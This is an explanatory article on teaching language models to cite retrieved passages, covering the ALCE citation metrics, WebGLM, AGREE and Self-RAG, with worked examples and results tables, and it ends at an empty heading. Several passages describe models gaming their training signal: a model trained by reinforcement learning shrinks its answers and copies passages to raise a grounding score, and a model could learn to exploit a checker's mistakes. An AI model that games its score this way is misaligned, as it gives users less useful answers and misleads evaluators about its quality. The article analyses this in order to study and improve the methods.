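# Training language models to cite sources with self-generated and synthetic data

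## How models are taught to cite, and why models write the examples

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their answers to factual questions read just as smoothly when they are false. Citations are one remedy. A search system finds passages on the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer where each sentence has a marker, such as [2], pointing to the passage it is based on. A reader who doubts a sentence can then check it against one short passage.

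Prompting, which means describing the task to a finished model and perhaps showing it an example or two, only partly succeeds in getting it to cite well. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark that scores cited answers automatically. On open-ended "explain" questions, the passages that ChatGPT cited fully supported only 51% of its sentences, compared with 3% for LLaMA-13B, an open model not trained to follow instructions. Doing better requires training on examples, ideally thousands of questions paired with good cited answers. Few people write such answers of their own accord, and the question collections behind ALCE contained none. Since 2023, a growing line of research has used models to write the examples and an automatic checker to remove the bad ones.

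### The task and its two common failures

The model takes a question and a set of passages and produces a list of sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, each sentence $s_i$ with a (possibly empty) set $C_i$ of cited passages. Many later studies took their details from ALCE. Its passages are 100 words long, because short passages are easier for people to verify and more of them fit into a model's input. Each sentence may cite at most three passages. Two of ALCE's question sets, ASQA and ELI5, appear throughout the literature. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers, and its source is Wikipedia. ELI5 contains mostly "why" and "how" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and its source is a large crawl of the web. Gao and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each.

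The opening example in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is an answer by Llama-2-Chat-70B that contains both of the common failures. Asked who has scored the most goals in world football, the model credited Lionel Messi with 1,281 and cited a passage that credits Pelé with that number. None of the passages supports the model's claim. The model then reported that one statistics foundation recognises only 767 goals, a figure that appears in passage 1, but it cited passage 2.

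Anyone making training data has to delete or rewrite an unsupported sentence. If only the citation is misplaced, a program can correct its number and leave the sentence as it is.

### Checking support by machine

An attribution checker is any automatic system that checks whether a cited passage supports a sentence. It can be a large language model with suitable instructions or a much smaller entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. When it checks a citation, the passage is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. Some papers refer instead to factual consistency models, which are similar, except that factual consistency doesn't cover opinions and small talk.

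The most common checker is called TRUE, though the name properly belongs to a benchmark. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) converted 11 collections of human judgements to a common yes-or-no format and compared 12 automatic measures on them. One of the best was an entailment model that the team had made from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues use the same name for a related model trained on a mixture of six datasets. The model in the 2022 comparison was trained on a single, different dataset, so its published accuracy figures do not apply exactly to the one Gao and colleagues use.

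Counting shared words would take far less computation than running an 11-billion-parameter model, but it can miss a false claim that reuses the source's words. In an example from Honovich and colleagues, a source says that Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums, and a paraphrase swaps the two men. Nearly every word matches, but the claim is wrong. On a collection of pairs like this, word overlap scored 51 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and the entailment model scored 86. Entailment models also make mistakes, on about one citation-recall judgement in seven according to the human check in the ALCE paper. They judge a sentence only against the passage, so a sentence that repeats a false passage still passes.

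### Citation recall and precision by hand

ALCE turns the checker's verdicts into two scores. Let $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ be 1 if the entailment model finds that the hypothesis follows, and 0 otherwise. A sentence has a recall of 1 if it cites something and its cited passages, joined together, entail it:

$$C_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1.$$

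Otherwise its recall is 0. Citation recall for the answer is the average over sentences.

Precision works citation by citation. A citation $c$ counts as irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations manage without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1.$$

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Citation precision is the average score over all citations in the answer.

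Take an invented case. Someone asks about the history of the Eiffel Tower, and the search returns five passages. Passage 1 dates the start of construction to January 1887, passage 2 dates its end to March 1889, passage 3 describes the tower as the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair, passage 4 mentions that crews repaint it about every seven years, and passage 5 gives its height. The model answers:

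> Construction began in January 1887 and ended in March 1889 [1][2]. The tower was the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair [3][4]. Crews repaint it about every seven years [5].

| Sentence | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| Construction dates [1][2] | 1: the two passages together entail it | [1] = 1 and [2] = 1: neither suffices alone, but removing either breaks the support |
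| World's Fair [3][4] | 1: passage 3 entails it | [3] = 1; [4] = 0, since passage 4 supports nothing here and passage 3 suffices |
| Repainting [5] | 0: passage 5 gives only the height | [5] = 0, because the sentence has a recall of 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. Later papers, including *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), also report citation F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.667 / (0.60 + 0.667), or about 63%.

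Replacing [5] with [4] and removing [4] from the sentence about the fair would raise all three scores to 100% without changing the text. If no passage had mentioned paint, the answer would have had the same scores of 67% and 60%, but changing the citations could not have raised them. Recall therefore doesn't distinguish a claim with the wrong citation from a claim that no passage supports. Precision can also penalize citations that offer partial support, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model also cites a sixth passage for the construction dates, and that passage confirms only the 1887 start. Readers might find the citation useful, but the metric marks it irrelevant because the entailment model can only answer yes or no.

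Neither score measures the quality of the answer itself. When Gao and colleagues answered each ASQA question with the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result, recall and precision both came to 98.7%. But those sentences contained only 19% of the short answers that the questions called for, compared with 40% for ChatGPT. This is why ALCE also scores correctness and fluency. Selecting training data by citation scores alone is risky because the easiest way to score well is to copy the source.

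### From human examples to synthetic ones

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a model by example. It trains the model further on example answers, making each word of an example more probable given the question, the passages and the words before it. Rejection sampling draws several answers to a question from a model, scores them, and keeps only the best or those that score above a threshold.

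Early systems relied on people for much of this. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on 6,209 demonstrations in which contractors searched the web, collected quotations and wrote referenced answers. Contractors also compared 21,548 pairs of model answers, and a second model learned from these comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers and returned the one the second model ranked highest. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of about 5,000 hours of work, mostly by people with university degrees. At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, called demonstrations "standard, but expensive" and did without them. They prompted the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher with a few examples,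 generated tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and had human raters pick out about 5,000 good ones for fine-tuning. Their system, GopherCite, still needed people to judge answers, including 33,242 pairs rated for a later stage of training.

In GopherCite, a model already wrote the examples and people filtered them. The remaining step was to automate the filtering, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did early on in *WebGLM*. They objected to WebGPT mainly because of its cost, since hiring full-time experts to write answers was beyond ordinary budgets. They gave an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, one worked example plus questions from ELI5 and retrieved web passages, and it wrote 83,000 cited answers. Many citation numbers were wrong even where the text was right, so a program compared each stretch of text with every passage by word overlap and reassigned the numbers. It then discarded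 answers that overlapped too little with the passages, cited too few of them, or had needed too many corrections. About 45,000 answers (54%) remained.

Human graders scored samples of the data for citation accuracy on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 2.37 before filtering and 2.69 after. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on each version, and the models' scores differed much less, at 2.66 without the filter and 2.74 with it. The model trained on unfiltered answers cited more accurately than those answers did. A plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that random citation errors cancel out in training because they have no consistent pattern for a model to learn. If so, a filter is most useful for removing systematic errors. Word overlap is poorly suited to catching those, as the swapped producer and drummer show.

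### The general loop

Later systems mostly replace word overlap with an entailment model or a large language model. The procedure around it is much the same everywhere:

1. Collect questions. Some methods need nothing else, while others also want a list of the facts that a good answer should contain.
2. Retrieve passages for each question and sample several answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
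3. Attach citations to the sentences, or check the ones that the model wrote.
4. Filter, by keeping either the best answer to each question or every answer above a threshold.
5. Fine-tune a model on what is left.
6. Repeat if wanted, with the newly trained model now writing the answers.

A filter can only choose among the answers that the model produces. If the model rarely cites well, few answers pass, and a question on which every sample fails drops out of the training set, which tilts the set towards easy questions. In *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) say that their system, START, begins with a round of artificial examples rather than with this loop because good samples are scarce. In these examples, the model writes the source documents as well as the answers.

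Systems differ in which model writes the training answers. In START and in AGREE, which was presented in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the model being trained writes its own. In WebGLM, a stronger model wrote them for a weaker one. This is distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's outputs. It usually gives better examples from the start, but access to the teacher costs money.

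The model that writes a sentence doesn't have to be the one that cites its source. In CaLF, the method of Aly and colleagues, the model cites as it writes, and the method then also tries substitute citations for each sentence. In AGREE, the model writes text without citations, and TRUE attaches to each sentence the passage that supports it best, or none if the support is too weak. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an add-on to Granite 3.2, a model with 8 billion parameters, that only inserts citations into finished answers. On ALCE, the add-on reached a citation F1 of 59.8 for answers written by Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 59.7 when Llama cited its own text. The add-on cited more sparingly, with higher precision and lower recall.

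Most training loops discard the rejected answers. Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because a model that sees only good answers may learn little more than what a citation looks like. START uses the rejected answers for preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The training measures this change against a frozen copy of the model to keep the model from drifting too far.

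The choice of judge probably matters most, and it is also the main weakness of these methods. AGREE and START both select their training data with TRUE and then report citation scores that TRUE computes. If TRUE regularly accepts some kind of unsupported sentence, such sentences can enter the training data and also raise the final score. Gao and colleagues found a mild form of this problem without any training, when they sampled four ChatGPT answers per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall according to TRUE. On a sample of ASQA questions, the score rose by 8.6 points according to TRUE but by 4.6 according to human raters. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9. The answers improved on both datasets, but by less than TRUE's scores indicated.

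## AGREE: an entailment model adds citations to the model's own answers

AGREE (Adaptation for GRounding EnhancEment) needs only a list of questions and an entailment model. It has a language model answer the questions, uses the entailment model to add citations to the answers, and fine-tunes the same language model on the result. Ye and colleagues, at Google Cloud AI and the University of Texas at Austin, used 2,500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of queries from real users; 1,000 from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated steps of reasoning; and 1,000 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking collection. AGREE does not use the reference answers that come with all three. Ye and colleagues tried the method on text-bison-001, a Google model that outsiders could reach only over the internet, and on the chat version of Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

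### From a question to a training example

A search model first retrieves five Wikipedia passages for each query. The untuned base model reads them and writes four different answers, each three to five sentences long. The prompt doesn't ask for citations. It also contains no worked examples, partly because they could bias the answers and partly because the tuned model won't be given any.

TRUE then compares every sentence with each of the five passages and gives each pair a support score between 0 and 1. Only the best passage for a sentence counts, and two cut-offs decide what happens next:

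| Best support score | What the training example contains |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | A citation to that passage |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | No citation and no label |
| 0.5 or below | No citation, and the sentence appears in a list of unsupported sentences after the answer |

The usual boundary for entailment is 0.5. Ye and colleagues set the higher bar for citations to make them more precise.

To choose among the four answers, AGREE computes a grounding score for each. For an answer $A$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and cited passages $C_1, \dots, C_n$, the score is

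$$\mathcal{G}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i),$$

where $\phi$ is now TRUE's support score. If $\phi$ could only be 0 or 1, this would be the citation recall of the previous section.

One training example in the paper answers a StrategyQA question about whether Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, could have seen the bald spot of Frankenstein's monster from above. The citations and label below are real, but the scores are invented for illustration. An uncited sentence counts as 0, as it does in citation recall.

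| Sentence, in brief | Best score | Treatment | Adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Wadlow could have seen it | 0.60 | Neither citation nor label | 0 |
| The monster has a square, bald head | 0.95 | Cites passage 1 | 0.95 |
| Wadlow stood 8 feet 11 inches tall | 0.05 | Listed as unsupported | 0 |
| John Bloom, at 7 feet 4 inches, played the monster | 0.90 | Cites passage 4 | 0.90 |

The grounding score is (0 + 0.95 + 0 + 0.90) / 4, or about 0.46. Wadlow's height is correct and the argument depends on it, but it gets the label because the model supplied it from memory and no passage confirms it. The first sentence has neither a citation nor a label, so its real score must have been between 0.5 and 0.7 if the pipeline applied its cut-offs. That is odd, because none of the five passages, as the paper prints them, mentions Wadlow.

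AGREE uses the answer with the highest grounding score as the training example, even if that score is low. This keeps hard questions that a minimum score would exclude, and AGREE labels the poorly grounded sentences in their answers.

Ye and colleagues also write down the goal that this procedure approximates. With $M_B$ for the base model, $M_A$ for the tuned one, $Q$ for the query and $D$ for the source passages, they want

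$$\max_{M_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{A \sim M_A(\cdot \mid Q, D)}\big[M_B(A \mid Q, D)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{G}(A) \ge \tau\}\big].$$

The tuned model should write answers that reach a grounding score of at least $\tau$ and that the base model would also have been likely to write. The second condition is roughly met because the training answers come from the base model. Picking the best of four answers helps meet the first, but no step enforces $\tau$.

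Like citation recall, the grounding score doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. An answer containing only the second and fourth sentences about Wadlow would score about 0.93, easily the highest, without answering the question. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning to maximize a similar score, the share of supported sentences. On ASQA, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of its text copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%, and the share of expected short answers included fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. AGREE optimizes for its score much less strongly, since it chooses once among four answers and never samples from the tuned model to make more data. Its correctness scores mostly held up, as the results below show. Ye and colleagues don't report answer length or copying, so a milder shift toward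 short, copied answers is possible.

### Learning to imitate the checker

In AGREE's training data, the base model writes the prose and TRUE places every citation. The tuned model therefore learns to cite the passages TRUE would have picked. If training worked perfectly, it would make the same choices as it writes, without anyone having to run TRUE.

The trained model would also reproduce TRUE's biases. Ye and colleagues expect their models to favour citations that fully support a sentence, because TRUE is poor at recognising partial support. AGREE also cites at most one passage per sentence, so its training data contains no examples of combining sources within a sentence. The sentence about the Eiffel Tower in the previous section, for example, needed one passage for the start of construction and another for the end. Neither passage entails the whole sentence, so AGREE would probably list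 it as unsupported, even though the two together prove it.

*Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a more recent project, places citations without a checker. A 27-billion-parameter model answered each question from a single passage known to be relevant. A program then shuffled that passage in with two to five misleading ones and added its number to the answer as the citation. An audit of the 40,000 examples found 3 wrong citations in 30,903. Because every answer relies on one passage, the method suits short factual questions better than the long answers in ALCE. About a fifth of the Greek examples contain only misleading passages, and the model trained on them learns to decline to answer. AGREE instead trains the model to answer anyway and point out the sentences it can't support.

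Ye and colleagues call this ability self-grounding, meaning that the model itself marks which passage supports each sentence and which sentences have no support. The model learns to write a single text containing the answer with its citations, followed by a list of the unsupported sentences, or "None" if there are none. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is enough to teach this. Ye and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and fine-tuning Llama took only two GPUs.

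### Results of tuning alone

The main comparison is with few-shot prompting, where the untuned model's prompt contains a few worked examples of cited answers, followed by the question and its passages. The table gives citation recall in percent. Separate columns give the results with the search step, which is explained further down.

| Test set | text-bison, prompted | text-bison, tuned | text-bison, tuned + search | Llama, prompted | Llama, tuned | Llama, tuned + search |
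|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52.1 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 62.0 |
| StrategyQA | 13.6 | 33.4 | 39.2 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 30.2 |
| ASQA | 47.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 50.2 | 64.0 |
| QAMPARI | 22.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 | 10.2 | 40.4 | 51.4 |
| Enterprise | 30.2 | 55.8 | 57.2 | 30.6 | 50.6 | 50.4 |

On ASQA, tuning raised text-bison's citation recall by 18.6 points and its citation precision from 49.8 to 70.5. Passages therefore support more of what the tuned model writes, at least according to TRUE, which also computes these scores. The model gave 39.5% of the expected short answers both before and after tuning, which is about what one would expect, since both versions read the same passages.

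After tuning, both models have their lowest recall on StrategyQA. This may be because StrategyQA answers, as in the Wadlow example, open with a conclusion ("Yes, he could") that follows from several facts together, and a single passage rarely states that conclusion.

Some of the improvement probably comes from better formatting. Ye and colleagues read the prompted models' outputs and found citations after the full stop, though the instructions required them before it. They also found more serious faults, such as citations to passages that were on the right subject but didn't support the sentence, and details that appeared in no passage. The paper doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixing the format and how much from choosing better passages.

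Another baseline helps show what TRUE contributes by itself. Text-bison answered from memory, and TRUE then searched for a passage to attach to each sentence. Recall on ASQA was only 38.0, below ordinary prompting. A checker can't do much for sentences that no passage supports, so it matters that the model writes from the passages. The most useful comparison is missing. Text-bison could write four answers from the passages, and TRUE could add the citations and pick the best, as it did when making the training data. That would show how much of TRUE's checking ability the tuned model learned.

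The tuned model takes less compute to run. It used 1,210 tokens (word fragments) per question, while prompting used about 2,800, mostly because of the worked examples. The method that attached citations to answers from memory used few tokens in the language model but another 3,520 in TRUE.

The Llama results are weaker evidence that the method works than the text-bison results, because the prompted baseline is so unstable. Gao and colleagues measured almost the same recall for this baseline on ASQA (38.4), but with a standard deviation of 5.9 over three runs. They also found that the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 50.9, slightly above the tuned 13B model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, prompted the 13B chat model themselves and got 60.0. The setups may differ, for example in the wording of the prompt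 or the randomness of sampling, but if 60.0 is the right baseline, tuning alone made Llama's citations worse on ASQA.

### Searching again for unsupported sentences

The list of unsupported sentences has a practical use when the model answers real questions. As Ye and Sun (2024), in *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding*, explain, it lets the model look for the evidence it lacks. The paper calls this test-time adaptation, although the model's weights don't change. It works as follows:

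1. Retrieve passages for the question, as many as the model can take.
2. Have the model write a cited answer and list its unsupported sentences.
3. Add the passages it cited to a running list of relevant passages.
4. If it listed any unsupported sentences, use them as new search queries. If not, search again with the original question.
5. Build a new set from the relevant passages followed by results that the model hasn't yet seen, cut it to the maximum number, and return to step 2.

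The experiments allowed four answers per question. The model writes each answer from scratch because Ye and colleagues found that new answers read more fluently than edited ones.

Two examples with text-bison show the two kinds of search. The model's first answer to a question about where the largest recorded wave occurred was Lituya Bay, Alaska. It had no citation because the model's passage only described a 1958 tsunami there. A search using the unsupported sentence found a passage stating that a landslide in the bay caused the highest wave on record, and the new answer cited that passage. The second question was who played the Weasley brothers in the Harry Potter films, and the first answer named the twins James and Oliver Phelps and cited a supporting passage. Since no sentence was unsupported, the next search used the question again and found that Chris Rankin played a third brother,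 Percy.

In the first example, the model had already guessed correctly, so the search only had to confirm the answer. Searching for a wrong guess may return passages on the wrong subject, and the paper doesn't examine how often that happens.

On ASQA, the search step raised text-bison's citation recall from 65.9 to 73.2 and its correctness, the share of expected short answers it gave, from 39.5% to 40.9%. Llama improved more, with recall rising from 50.2 to 64.0, a larger increase than tuning produced, and correctness from 35.7% to 39.4%. With the search step, each question takes 4,840 tokens, four times as many as without it.

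These gains are weak evidence that the models can identify which of their sentences lack support. The loop also adds three more chances to retrieve useful passages, and repeated searches with the original question might have achieved much of the same improvement. Ye and colleagues don't test that variant or measure how often the labels are correct.

AGREE's tuning and search steps are easy to confuse when later papers cite it. On ASQA, Huang and colleagues report a citation F1 of 80.0 for their system, START, and 65.4 for AGREE. The 65.4 matches Llama with the search step. Tuning alone gives a recall of 50.2 and a precision of 55.3, for an F1 of about 52.6, so the table overstates AGREE's score as a comparison of training methods.

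### New kinds of questions, and a stronger teacher

AGREE used no questions from ASQA, QAMPARI or Enterprise for training. QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films in which an actress appeared, and each item needs its own citation. Prompted models did badly at this, and tuning raised text-bison's citation recall from 22.7 to 60.1. On ALCE's measure of how complete the lists were, text-bison barely changed, from 20.3 to 20.1, but Llama fell from 21.0 to 17.1. After tuning and searching, Llama had a citation recall of 51.4 on QAMPARI, far above the 20.5 that Gao and colleagues measured for ChatGPT with prompting. On ASQA, ChatGPT had the higher recall, 73.6 against Llama's 64.0.

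Enterprise is a private Google collection of 580 customer-support questions. The model answers them from customer-service documents instead of Wikipedia. Recall rose from 30.2 to 55.8 for text-bison and from 30.6 to 50.6 for Llama, which is the best sign in the paper that the citing skill isn't tied to encyclopedia text. The collection has no reference answers, so these results don't show whether the answers stayed as useful. The search step added almost nothing here.

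Training on a variety of questions seems to help with transfer. A version of text-bison trained only on Natural Questions scored 43.7 on QAMPARI and 40.5 on Enterprise, compared with 60.1 and 55.8 for the version trained on all three sources. On Natural Questions, the gap was only 5.6 points. If the first version trained on just the 2,500 questions from Natural Questions, it also had fewer examples, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

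ELI5 looks harder. Ye and colleagues didn't test AGREE on it, but Li and colleagues list a citation recall of 21.6 for AGREE with Llama, compared with 17.3 for prompting. AGREE's answers covered 9.4% of the expected claims, compared with 13.4% for prompting. Li and colleagues note this trade-off between correctness and citation quality in several systems. ELI5's questions and web passages are further from AGREE's training data than ASQA's are.

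Ye and colleagues also tried AGREE as distillation, training Llama on cited answers from text-bison, a stronger model. Without any searching, Llama's recall was 58.5 on ASQA and 52.5 on QAMPARI, compared with 50.2 and 40.4 when it learned from its own answers. TRUE placed the citations in both sets of training data, so the difference must come from the sentences. Text-bison's passages supported more of what it wrote, and Llama picked up some of that. Correctness on ASQA hardly changed, at 35.2%. On Enterprise, however, Llama's recall was lower after learning from text-bison (48.1) than after learning from itself (50.6).

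## Self-RAG: GPT-4's judgements become words the model can write

A model tuned with AGREE lists its unsupported sentences after finishing an answer. The model in *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead rates each sentence as it writes, and the ratings help decide which of several drafts goes into the answer. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model retrieved passages to write from.

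A language model writes by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. Asai and colleagues, at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM, added "reflection tokens" to Llama-2's vocabulary, each of which stands for a judgement. The model learns when to write "fully supported" the same way it learns when to write any other token. It also gives every possible judgement a probability, which makes a finer score than a yes or no.

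| Judgement | Where it appears | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Would a search help? | Before a sentence | Yes, no, or continue with the earlier passage |
| Is the passage relevant to the request? | After the passage | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Does the passage support the sentence? | After the sentence | Fully, partially, not at all |
| Is the answer useful? | At the end of the answer | 5 (best) to 1 |

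The usefulness rating ignores truth, so a complete and confident answer can get a 5 even if it is false.

### A training example

One training example in the paper begins with a request to identify the two types of computer memory. The table shows the example in order, with the text shortened.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Search? | Yes |
| Passage | Computer memory stores information for immediate use; other names are primary storage and main memory |
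| Relevance | Relevant |
| Sentence | Primary or main memory is the memory that a computer can access directly |
| Support | Fully supported |
| Search? | Yes |
| Passage | Memory is volatile or non-volatile; primary storage is an example of the volatile kind |
| Relevance | Relevant |
| Sentence | Primary memory is fast but volatile, so it loses its data when the power goes off |
| Support | Partially supported |
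| Rest of the answer | … |
| Usefulness | 5 |

The second sentence is only partially supported because the passage doesn't explain what happens to volatile memory without power.

The answers in Self-RAG's training data come from a public collection of model-written answers, and the passages were retrieved afterwards. In AGREE, the base model reads the passages before it writes. The trained Self-RAG model also reads first, because each passage comes before its sentence in the training text. The training loss excludes the passage text, so the model learns to write from the passages but not to reproduce them.

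### From GPT-4 to the critic to the generator

Having GPT-4 label everything would have been expensive and hard for others to reproduce, so Asai and colleagues used it for only a sample of about 47,000 judgements. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the critic, to imitate those labels, then used it to annotate the full set of 145,619 requests and answers. A second Llama-2 model, the generator, trained on the annotated text and learned to produce both the words and the judgements. Once trained, the generator runs without GPT-4 or the critic.

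GPT-4 can make errors in its judgements, and the critic trained on them can add more. The authors compared their own judgements with GPT-4's on 20 examples per type, and the critic's judgements with GPT-4 labels held out from its training.

| Judgement | GPT-4 labels | Authors agree with GPT-4 | Critic agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 12,594 | 95% | 93.8% |
| Relevance | 19,317 | 95% | 80.2% |
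| Support | 11,181 | 90% | 93.5% |
| Usefulness | 3,831 | 80% | 73.5% |

The paper's main text reports that the critic agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types of judgement, but only two of the four types reach that level. One of them is support, which matters most for citations. If GPT-4's errors and the critic's are independent, the critic would match the authors on support about 84% of the time. This estimate is very rough because GPT-4's 90% agreement with the authors comes from 18 of 20 examples.

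GPT-4's instructions for judging support also contain a mistake. They reserve "fully supported" for sentences that nearly repeat part of the evidence, but their only worked example breaks this rule. It gives that rating to a sentence listing uses of word embeddings (numerical representations of words), even though two of the uses, text classification and understanding synonyms, appear nowhere in the evidence. This could have taught GPT-4, and through it the critic and the generator, to accept lists with a few unsupported items. In one printed output, though, the trained model gave only "partially supported" to a sentence about a singer that named languages missing from the passage. The paper doesn't measure how often the model rates such sentences as fully supported.

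The critic keeps every answer but chooses which passages go into it. For each sentence that needs evidence, it looks through the search results for passages that are relevant and at least partially support the sentence. If several qualify, the one the search engine ranked highest goes in. If none does, a random passage goes in with its unfavourable label.

Badly supported sentences therefore stay in the training data, and the generator learns to write them. It also learns to mark them, which limits the harm because the marks can be used to avoid such sentences when it answers real questions. If a filter had removed these sentences, the generator would have seen few examples of "no support".

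Models chose all the evidence and wrote every judgement in this data, but only part of the remaining text is synthetic. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) list the origins of the general instruction collections that Self-RAG draws on in *How Far Can Camels Go?*. Models wrote the answers in three of them (Alpaca, GPT-4 Alpaca and ShareGPT), which supply 64,727 of the 145,619 pairs, or 44%. People wrote the 9,464 answers from Open Assistant. Another 17,817 pairs come from FLAN, which repackages older language-processing datasets. The remaining 53,611 come from question-answering, fact-checking and conversation datasets that predate ChatGPT, whose answers mostly come from people.

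### Choosing between sentences

When Self-RAG answers a question, it writes one candidate sentence from each retrieved passage and scores the candidates. For a request $x$, a passage $d$, the answer so far $y_{<t}$ and a candidate $y_t$, the score is

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + w_{\text{rel}}\,s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\,s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\,s_{\text{use}}.$$

The first term is the probability of the text itself. The others come from the reflection tokens. $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the probability of "relevant" as opposed to "irrelevant". The support score gives half credit for partial support,

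$$s_{\text{sup}} = p(\text{fully}) + 0.5\,p(\text{partially}),$$

where the probabilities of the three support tokens add up to 1. $s_{\text{use}}$ is the expected usefulness rating, rescaled so that a 1 counts as −1 and a 5 as +1. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower was built, and the model answers in one sentence. Candidate A, "Construction began in January 1887," comes from a passage that dates the start of construction. Candidate B, "Workers built it between January 1887 and March 1889," comes from a passage that dates only the end, and the model adds the start from memory. All the numbers are invented. The text probability is an average per token, since the probability of a whole sentence would be close to zero.

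| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Text probability | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Relevance score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fully / partially / not supported | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.15 / 0.75 / 0.10 |
| Support score | 0.94 | 0.525 |
| Usefulness score | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| **Total, support weight 1** | 2.49 | **2.525** |
| **Total, support weight 2** | **3.43** | 3.05 |

With the default weights, the fuller answer scores slightly higher. Doubling the weight on support makes the model choose the sentence that its passage fully supports, even though that sentence answers only half the question. A user can make this change without retraining. A stricter option is to discard every candidate marked "no support".

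Asai and colleagues tried different support weights on ASQA with the 7B model. Heavier weights raised citation precision but lowered MAUVE, ALCE's measure of fluency, which compares the statistics of a model's text with those of human text. Their explanation is that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support.

For longer answers, Self-RAG keeps the two best partial answers at each step and extends both. With five passages, it generates up to ten candidates for each sentence in the final answer. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) accordingly groups Self-RAG with methods that improve answers by using more computation to produce them. Some of Self-RAG's advantage over ordinary prompting may come from this extra search. As in AGREE, each sentence has only one source.

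### Citations on ASQA

All the models in this table received retrieved passages when answering. The last column shows exact match, the share of expected short answers that appear word for word in the output.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 13B | 70.3 | 71.3 | 31.7 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1 | 76.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 19.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
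| Llama-2 7B, same data without tokens or passages | 5.0 | 7.5 | 31.0 |

Self-RAG 13B has higher precision than ChatGPT and lower recall. Their citation F1 scores are almost equal, at 70.8 and 70.4, which is a good result for a model that anyone can download.

Most of the gap in the last row probably reflects whether the model writes citations at all, though Asai and colleagues take the row as evidence that the gains don't come from the training data alone. The baseline had to follow a long instruction about numbering its sources, with no worked examples and no cited answers in its training. Self-RAG's instruction doesn't mention citations and doesn't need to, because the passage behind each candidate is already known. A fairer test of reflection tokens would have the baseline write one sentence from each passage too, and attach that passage's number automatically.

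Self-RAG is also difficult to compare with AGREE. Self-RAG 13B's recall of 71.3 is higher than the 64.0 that Llama-2-Chat 13B reached with AGREE's tuning and search step, but 3,897 of Self-RAG's training pairs came from ASQA itself, while AGREE used no ASQA pairs.

Self-RAG's citation scores have one clear advantage over AGREE's, because the evaluation that Asai and colleagues released uses TRUE, while the training labels derive from GPT-4's judgements. If Self-RAG had learned to exploit GPT-4's mistakes, this would raise its citation scores only where TRUE makes the same mistakes.

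### Why so few of the expected answers?

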